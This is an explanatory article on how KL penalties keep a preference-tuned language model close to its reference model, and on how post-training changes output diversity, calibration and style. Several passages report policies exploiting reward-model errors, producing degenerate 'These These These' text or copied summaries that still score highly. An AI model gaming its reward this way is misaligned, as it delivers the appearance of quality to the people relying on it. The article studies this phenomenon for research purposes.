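# Keeping a language model close to its pretrained output distribution during preference fine-tuning

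## What does it mean to preserve a model's output distribution?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and later stages adjust it until it answers questions and follows instructions. In one of these later stages, preference fine-tuning, people or another model standing in for them judge which of several responses is better, and training makes the better kind more probable. This tends to have side effects. A model tuned for helpfulness can become less fluent, give nearly the same answer every time, or get worse at tasks the training wasn't meant to affect, so developers usually limit how far the tuned model moves from an earlier version of itself. This is commonly described as "staying close to the original output distribution", but that phrase leaves open how to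 measure closeness and which of several models could count as the original.

### Tokens and whole responses

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

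π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. These products shrink quickly (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 1 in 38,000), so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Small changes at each token also compound. If fine-tuning raises each of those hundred probabilities from 0.90 to 0.95, the whole response becomes about 220 times as probable.

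The output distribution is the full set of these response probabilities for every prompt. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over possible actions is called a "policy", and the literature uses that word for the model in training. What a user sees also depends on the procedure that samples from the distribution, which Nathan Lambert treats separately in *Course Prereqs*, the refresher slides for his course on post-training. For instance, dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 before the softmax turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06 without changing the network's weights.

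### What each training stage changes

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to each next token in the corpus. The resulting model, called the pretrained or base model, has most of the knowledge and fluency that later stages use, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may repeat the question or write several more.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on prompts paired with example responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than just continue text.

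Training a reward model does not change the policy. Annotators compare responses, and developers use these comparisons to fit a second network, the reward model, that gives each response a single score. Developers usually follow Bradley and Terry in assuming that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Under their model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

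In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. Many current pipelines then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is correct.

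### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory recur throughout this subject. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a curt answer A and a fuller answer B. A model that gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500 nats. An even split has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two responses, and a model that always gives A has zero entropy.

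The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence, KL(p || q), is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Its value depends on the order of p and q, so each order has its own name. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, is KL(policy || reference) and averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy) and averages over the reference model's responses.

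Let the reference model be (0.8, 0.2) and the policy (0.5, 0.5).

Reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats

Forward KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

The gap between forward and reverse KL is modest here, but it can be enormous. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, the same as the even split. Its forward KL is infinite, because the reference model sometimes produces B and this policy never does. Lambert's chapter *Regularization*, in his book on RLHF, explains that in general, reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference model puts little, while forward KL penalizes giving little probability to outputs the reference model makes likely. The even split has more variety than the reference model and the policy that always answers A has none, but both have the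 same reverse KL, so you can't learn much from a single KL figure about how a policy has changed.

The practice of tying a model to a frozen copy in this way comes from control theory, where "KL control" means maximising a reward while penalising deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from a corpus of 30,000 songs, froze one copy, and trained another with rewards for obeying rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019),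 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

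With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible 24-token responses to a single prompt. Summing over all of them is infeasible, so in training the KL divergence is always estimated from sampled responses.

### Close to which model?

In the standard setup, the reference model is the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues use this definition, and when no SFT model is available, they train a substitute on the preferred responses. Lambert describes the reference as most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Ziegler and colleagues often started from the pretrained model instead, but they first lowered its temperature and, for the story tasks, fine-tuned it on a corpus of books.

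A policy's KL divergence from the reference model, usually the SFT model, does not measure how far the policy is from the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model gives a curt answer with probability 0.2 and SFT raises that to 0.8. A policy identical to the SFT model has zero KL divergence from the reference but is 0.832 nats from the pretrained model.

SFT often causes the largest shift away from the pretrained model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. In the models built for step-by-step reasoning, SFT removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity, and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. In the general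 instruction-following models, the figures were 38% and 23 points. Six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% on average. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compares stages on open-ended questions and also finds that outputs are already strikingly similar after SFT. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a different measure of diversity and finds that every later stage lowers it further. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures KL divergence in models trained on mathematical reasoning and finds a similar pattern, with consistently larger divergence from the starting model after SFT than after reinforcement learning. A penalty on drift from the SFT model does not measure any of the change that happened during SFT.

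An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the pretrained Llama 2 ranked each token. The pretrained model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that moved in the ranking mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same test to a model after SFT on reasoning data and found 78.9% of positions unchanged.

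The two sets of findings are compatible because rank is a coarse measure. If the top token's probability goes from 0.4 to 0.99, its rank doesn't change, even though the combined probability of all the alternatives has fallen from 0.6 to 0.01. Lin and colleagues also found that divergence was largest in the first few tokens, which set the direction of the response, and much smaller later, where both models are continuing text the tuned model began. Agreement on most tokens is good evidence that the tuned model kept its knowledge from pretraining, but its output distribution may still have changed substantially.

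Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models drop the KL penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model.

### Four things one might want to keep

Preserving a model can mean preserving its probabilities, fluency, variety or ability at tasks. Keeping the probabilities exactly the same also preserves the other three, given the same sampling settings. But a model can keep the other three while its probabilities change, and it can keep one of the three while losing another.

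Loss of fluency is the easiest to see. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a positive-sentiment score with no KL penalty, and it continued every story with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment model scored this output as 99.97% positive. When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy produced slightly more varied gibberish, because the bonus spreads probability more widely without keeping it on coherent text.

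Post-training can make a model's outputs more fluent but less varied. In Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 study, the pretrained model's 16 stories for a writing prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, by a measure that counts effectively different outputs. After full post-training the number was about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the post-trained stories in more than 97% of comparisons. On the same task, the reasoning model's vocabulary was much more varied than the pretrained model's, even though its stories were more alike in meaning. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the pretrained model, so their figures probably understate the pretrained model's variety.

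Task ability also divides into what a model can do at all and what it does reliably. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every Olmo 3 model tested, including the pretrained one, solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the pretrained model solved 56% and the reasoning model 93%. Training moved probability away from wrong answers, which made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Some of the lost diversity is harmless because it comes from producing fewer wrong answers, and how much depends on the task. For short Python programs, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained among correct outputs, compared with 83% for instructions with checkable constraints.

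### Why nobody wants total preservation

If the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero on every prompt, both models assign the same probability to each response. Their average scores are then the same under any reward model or panel of judges. Any alignment gain therefore requires changing the probability of some response, which makes the KL positive.

A pretrained distribution also contains much that fine-tuning should remove. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about it, but a model that faithfully reproduced its training text might assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The same problem arises with code, because the training text contains far more mediocre programs than excellent ones.

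Prompting can change a model's responses without changing its weights or its output distribution for any given input. Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and as few as three worked examples before the user's question, and strong pretrained models then matched or beat some fine-tuned ones on their evaluation. The added text changed the input, so the responses to the user's question came from a different part of the same distribution.

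In the two-answer example, suppose that judges always prefer the fuller answer B. The reference model gives B 20% of the time, and the even-split policy gives it 50% of the time, with a reverse KL of 0.223 nats from the reference. The policy that always answers A has the same reverse KL but never gives the preferred answer. A policy must therefore drift from the reference to improve on it, but drift doesn't guarantee improvement. Drift that raises the measured score can also make the text worse. When Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment policy move further from its reference model, reward rose but the text became less natural.

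## Why does preference fine-tuning change more than the preferences ask for?

Some of the change from fine-tuning is intended. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Fine-tuning is meant to remove that kind of rambling. But preference fine-tuning also changes properties that no labeller expressed a view on. This would happen even if the labellers' judgements were perfect, and the flaws in real judgements make it worse.

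### Properties that the reward ignores

Training raises the average reward, which doesn't depend on how a policy divides probability among responses with the same score. Suppose the fuller answer B from the earlier example comes in two wordings, one with an optional "that" and one without, and both score the same. A policy gets the same average reward whether it always uses one wording or alternates between them. The reward therefore doesn't preserve the original split, and chance can determine the new one. If the policy happens to sample one wording more often in the early batches, training reinforces that wording more often, and the policy then samples it even more.

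Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, isolated this effect by using reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events had two correct phrasings, one of them shorter by a known number of tokens. With no length penalty and no KL penalty, the reward favoured neither phrasing, yet the trained models' preference for the shorter one ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. With a length penalty, the models chose the shorter phrasing almost every time, whatever the seed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made that shift more gradual but did not stop it.

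### Errors in a learned reward

A reward model learns from noisy human judgements. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and it agreed with the labellers on 75.8% of held-out pairs. The labellers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so disagreement among people probably accounts for much of the remaining quarter.

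Training favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model misjudged it. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, then when a response scores four points above average, two of those points come from quality and two from error, on average. As training raises the score, the policy also moves towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model is likely to make larger errors.

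Kirk and colleagues took their comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the best-known early demonstration of this problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons of summaries and trained policies against it. With light optimisation, labellers preferred the new summaries to those of the supervised model. As the policies drifted further from the supervised model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often, and the most heavily optimised summaries were barely coherent. The final policies were therefore trained with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model.

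Some reward errors start with the labellers. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the article. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers in that project often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the trained models reflected this. A KL penalty can limit how far a policy exploits such errors, but removing them requires better labels.

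### Why even a perfect reward reduces variety

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the problem would remain even with a flawless reward. The policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. Any probability on even a slightly worse response lowers the average, so maximizing the average means removing that probability.

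In idealised training, each round multiplies the odds of a better response over a worse one by a fixed factor. For example, the reference model gives the fuller answer B 20% of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.5.

| Rounds | Probability of B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.240 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

If the labellers preferred B only slightly, the factor would be smaller and training would be slower, but the policy would still eventually stop producing A.

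Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task such as translation, where people may want only the best answer, because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty. They add that a model's most probable output is often poor, and that methods that use the whole distribution, such as voting among several samples, often do better.

Their paper contains no experiments of its own. As evidence of collapse, it cites earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and less varied. It names the frequency of repetitions as one measure of collapse. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised policy produced such repetition in its "These These These" stories.

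Later experiments found the same tendency in larger models. *SuperHF* (2023) tested a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a LLaMA model on its own high-scoring responses. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its completions were nearly identical to one another. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, its rewards were slightly lower, and its completions were about as varied as the original model's. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy fell continuously during RLHF and was lower on mathematics, code and logic than on creative writing and role play.

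The kind of reward also affects how much diversity a model loses. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They found that training with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the pretrained model's diversity, while training with pass-or-fail code tests kept 88%.

### One set of weights for every prompt

A language model computes its output distributions for all prompts from the same weights, so an update that changes one response also changes responses to other prompts, usually most for similar prompts. This is partly why DPO can lower the probability of the responses that labellers preferred.

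In the experiment with shorter phrasings, Clark and colleagues tested their models on constructions that the training never included. The tendency to drop "that" carried over to phrases such as "sure that" and "so that". Of the four unrelated constructions they tested, only the genitive (the choice between "the dog's owner" and "the owner of the dog") shifted towards the shorter form, and only without a KL penalty.

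Side effects can be harder to predict in deployed models. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word from the responses of seven instruction-tuned models. Their answers became 14–48% less comprehensive, while pretrained models showed no systematic loss under the same bans. Generating the response in two passes recovered 59–96% of its length, so the tuned models still had most of the relevant knowledge. Tuning seems to have made them depend on a few familiar templates to use that knowledge.

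*Represented but misread* (2026) found a side effect when models had to tell students' group-chat messages from AI-written ones, a task even further from ordinary preference data. Most post-trained models treated long words, many nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but in this corpus the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. With one exception, the pretrained models relied less on these misleading cues. The paper suggests that post-trained models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but it lacks the data to test this. These two studies compare models before and after all of post-training, so the side effects could come from SFT as easily as from preference fine-tuning.

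### Better on new inputs, less varied on each

Kirk and colleagues designed their 2023 study to separate the stages. They started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and compared an SFT model, an RLHF model trained from it with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 draws sixteen responses from the SFT model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so it uses the reward without changing any weights. They used GPT-4 to judge quality, and its judgments matched those of human labellers on 69–74% of individual comparisons.

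RLHF beat SFT on Reddit posts like those in training and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. In a separate instruction-following test, RLHF's advantage was largest on multi-step instructions, the inputs least like the training data. Measuring only lost variety would miss this gain.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its summaries of different posts were no more alike than the SFT model's on the word-sequence and meaning measures. This suggests that training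 the shared weights, not just the reward, causes the similarity across posts.

These results compare RLHF with SFT, so they don't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed. They also come mainly from summarization. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the two, perhaps because the measures are better suited to short outputs.

Their result on the KL penalty is harder to explain. They expected a stronger penalty to preserve variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model. But when they trained with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, higher values gave less varied and generally worse summaries. Later work, including the *SuperHF* result, found the opposite effect on diversity. When *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 on Gemma-2B, diversity went up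 while the reward-model score went down.

The later pattern fits the theory better. With a large enough coefficient, the best policy is almost the same as the SFT model, so its outputs should be about as varied. The 2023 result therefore probably reflects how those runs trained, though nobody has shown what went wrong. It is still a useful warning that a stronger penalty in the training objective does not guarantee a more varied model.

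### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives answers a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but a preference reward usually includes no such penalty.

Concentrating probability on fewer outputs reduces variety, and it can also worsen calibration even if the model's answers don't change. Suppose a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right. If training raises that probability to 0.99 and the answers stay the same, the model is still right 80% of the time but is now overconfident by 19 percentage points.

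The standard example comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and post-training made the match much worse. OpenAI did not publish results for the separate stages, so it is unclear whether SFT or RLHF caused this. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the general pattern more cautiously, saying that pretrained models often have well-calibrated probabilities and that RLHF models may lose this calibration.

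A related problem is that a model can give too narrow a range of answers when it needs to produce a realistic spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models open-ended survey questions 200 times each. When asked for an occupation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave answers with an entropy of 0.73 nats, equivalent to about two equally likely occupations. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is similar in size, had an entropy of 3.82 nats, equivalent to about 46. This large gap suggests that the range of a model's answers depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

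The measured loss of variety also depends on the prompt. Using ten paraphrases of the occupation question raised Qwen's entropy to 1.91 nats, equivalent to about seven equally likely occupations, while changes in spacing and punctuation had little effect. A test with one fixed wording can therefore overstate how much variety a model has lost. But variety across paraphrases doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, since it may favour a different answer for each wording.

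### Hard-to-read text in current models

Most of the evidence above comes from small or old models. Clark and colleagues examined nine recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5, as well as five small open models. They collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, then counted features that psycholinguists associate with slow or difficult reading. One is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "asymmetry bites". Others are word pairs that never occur in a reference corpus and three or more nouns in a row.

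All nine recent models used more of these lifeless subjects and more rare word sequences than human writers did in comparable genres. Translating each sentence into Japanese and back usually produced a plainer wording of the same content. But machine translation pushes any text towards common phrasing, so the comparison with human writing is the stronger evidence.

Predictability is a poor measure of how easy a text is to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts that readers spend longer per word on AI text than on human text, even though the words in AI text are on average 6.5% less surprising in context. AI text can use uncommon words where the context makes them easy to predict.

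Clark and colleagues think that verifiable rewards are a more plausible cause of this style than human feedback. Human raters tend to favour longer responses, while a program that checks a mathematical answer doesn't test whether anyone can follow the working. Combined with limits on length, a reward based on such a check could favour dense text. Their small Qwen experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but not that it explains the style of the recent models.

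Their best evidence on training stages comes from Olmo 3, where the difficult features increase from the pretrained model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model. However, developers didn't train the models in that order. According to Karouzos and colleagues, they built the instruction-following model from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and then trained it on broader data. The reasoning model also could have learned a dense style by imitation before its own reinforcement learning began, because its SFT data came from two other reasoning models.

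The trend can be at least partly reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on these measures of difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of them.

### Is RLHF the cause?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that alignment training does not cause the typical AI style. The study covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained from scratch to test a remedy. For each of the other 13, it counts 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs, then divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large text corpus. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's outputs as in the corpus.

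Only four comparisons set a pretrained model against an instruction-tuned one:

| Model | Mean ratio, pretrained | Mean ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The table doesn't support Mahapatra's strong claim, based on the p-values, that tuning makes no difference. The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a high p-value shows only that the test could not distinguish those changes from noise. The averages are very noisy because a few rare features dominate each one. In the tuned OLMo model, headers alone account for more than 80% of the mean, partly because headers are about 800 times rarer in OLMo's baseline corpus than in the one used for most of the other models.

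The Mistral comparison also pairs version 0.3 of the pretrained model with version 0.2 of the tuned one. Every prompt asks for an expository essay, while the baseline covers all kinds of text, so some of the apparent distortion is just the difference between essays and other text. The study does show that pretrained models already depart from that baseline when they write essays, so RLHF can't have caused that part of the distortion.

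*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) is a small check on one of the same pairs. In ten essays each, pretrained Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned version produced none. The tuned version also used fewer formatting features. An OpenAI model in the same study produced 14 em dashes per 1,000 words. If pretrained models start with similar habits, tuning by different developers can make the same habit more or less common. But the pretrained Llama essays contained only about four em dashes in total, and the comparison did not include OpenAI's pretrained model.

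Neither Clark and colleagues' survey nor Mahapatra's separates SFT from preference training. Karouzos and colleagues come closer, because they measured Olmo 3 after each stage. They attribute the reasoning model's steep loss of variety during SFT to narrow training data from two teachers. When developers retrained that checkpoint on data from more sources, it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO reduced variety more in the retrained model, probably because it had more left to lose.

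Later reinforcement learning slightly increased the reasoning model's diversity, but on school mathematics it reduced the instruction-following model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's. The effect of a training stage therefore depends on the model that earlier stages produced. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which used a controlled series of models, likewise found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently.

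### Telling wanted drift from damage

A single KL figure doesn't separate wanted drift from damage, so telling them apart takes some measure of quality.

When answers can be checked, researchers can measure how much of the loss in diversity persists among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that this share was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 57–64% on mathematics. This portion is real narrowing, which matters for a system that relies on several independent attempts but not for a student who needs one correct proof.

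Majority voting tests that second use directly. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24% and the reasoning model's by only 0.4%. Most of that difference is unsurprising, since the reasoning model had few wrong answers left to correct. A fairer comparison uses two models that were both about 49% accurate on algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

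Stories, advice and other open-ended text have no answer key, so quality judgements have to be combined with measures of variety, and style has to be compared with human writing from the same genre. Calibration needs a separate test that compares confidence with accuracy. Repeating the training with different seeds can also help. If a habit ends up at 0% with one seed and 100% with another, as the choice of phrasing did in the Qwen experiment, the reward did not select for it.

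## How does a KL penalty limit drift?

With a KL penalty in the objective, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, instead of one that puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. The exact weights can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y, E is the average over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of drift. In practice, the training code charges each sampled response separately, replacing its reward with r(y) − β ln[π(y)/ref(y)]. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, a β of 0.1 takes 0.23 off that response's reward. A response that has become less likely gets a bonus instead.

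*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π || ref) = H(π) + E[ln ref(y)]

H(π) is an entropy bonus, and the other term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues tried a plain entropy bonus, which lacks the second term.

To find the best policy, write the reward as β ln exp(r(y)/β), so that everything fits under one logarithm:

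J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising KL(π || π*). The penalty is a different divergence, which measures the distance from the policy to the reference model. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence also holds when a network can't represent π* exactly. The best policy it can represent is then the one with the lowest reverse KL to π*.

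### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good response, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At a β of 1, the optimal policy multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. Dividing by their sum, 1.749, gives the new probabilities. At a β of 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981.

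| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| Fair response | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Good response | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.912 |
| Mean reward | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.54 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.31 |

The first 0.25 nats of drift add 0.46 to the mean reward, while the next 2.28 nats add only 1.10. At the optimum, a small increase in KL raises the mean reward by β times that increase, so at a β of 0.25 another 0.01 nats would add about 0.0025.

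As β decreases, entropy first rises and then falls. At a β of 1, the optimal policy is more varied than the reference model because it makes two less common responses more likely. At a β of 0.25, it gives the good response nine times out of ten. The penalty limits how far probabilities move from the reference, but whether this preserves variety depends on which responses the rewards favor.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

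Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum using Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the poor response is 14 times as likely as the good one under the reference model. At a β of 1, the evidence favours the good response by 7.4 to 1, so the poor response is still 1.9 times as likely. At a β of 0.25, the evidence favours the good response by 2,981 to 1, so it becomes 213 times as likely as the poor one.

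On this view, fine-tuning has two separate steps, defining the desired distribution and finding a way to sample from something close to it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does the second step by adjusting the network's weights, a method statisticians call variational inference. Filtering can reach the same distribution without training. In the example, with a β of 1, a system could draw responses from the reference model and keep every good one, 37% of the fair ones and 14% of the poor ones. The responses it kept would follow π* exactly, but it would need about four draws for each one kept.

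Separating the steps helps to diagnose whether a model behaves badly because the target distribution was wrong or because training didn't get close to it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works by matching a distribution rather than by maximising reward. Removing the penalty leads to the collapse described earlier, whereas a method that matches a similar target using forward KL gets comparable results without reinforcement learning.

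The argument explains what the penalty does, but it doesn't show that the reference model is the right prior. Someone who wants ten different answers could reward diversity directly instead of relying on the reference model's variety. If a system only needs its single best answer, keeping probability on other answers has no value in itself.

Korbak and colleagues note that their account did not yet explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. The optimum does follow this pattern when drift is small. Its gain in reward is then about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference model, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL. In the three-response example with β = 1, the formula gives a gain of 0.41, and the true gain is 0.46.

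Trained policies can fall well short of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for a small sentiment model by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r(y)/β). After training on two million continuations, their policy earned clearly less reward than the optimal policy with the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at low KL, because at high KL the optimal policy mostly produces responses that the reference model almost never does.

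### What the optimum takes from the reference model

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on reward, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero however high its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. Suppose a correct answer has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 1, while everything else scores 0. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of only 0.05%. At a β of 0.03, the answer would dominate the optimal policy, but training uses only responses the policy samples, and it would take about a trillion samples to see this one once. *SAGE* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty therefore neglects rare correct solutions, including those that use a different line of reasoning.

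Responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Without a penalty, the split between equally good wordings can depend on chance, as it did in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but any positive β makes the reference model's split the only optimal one.

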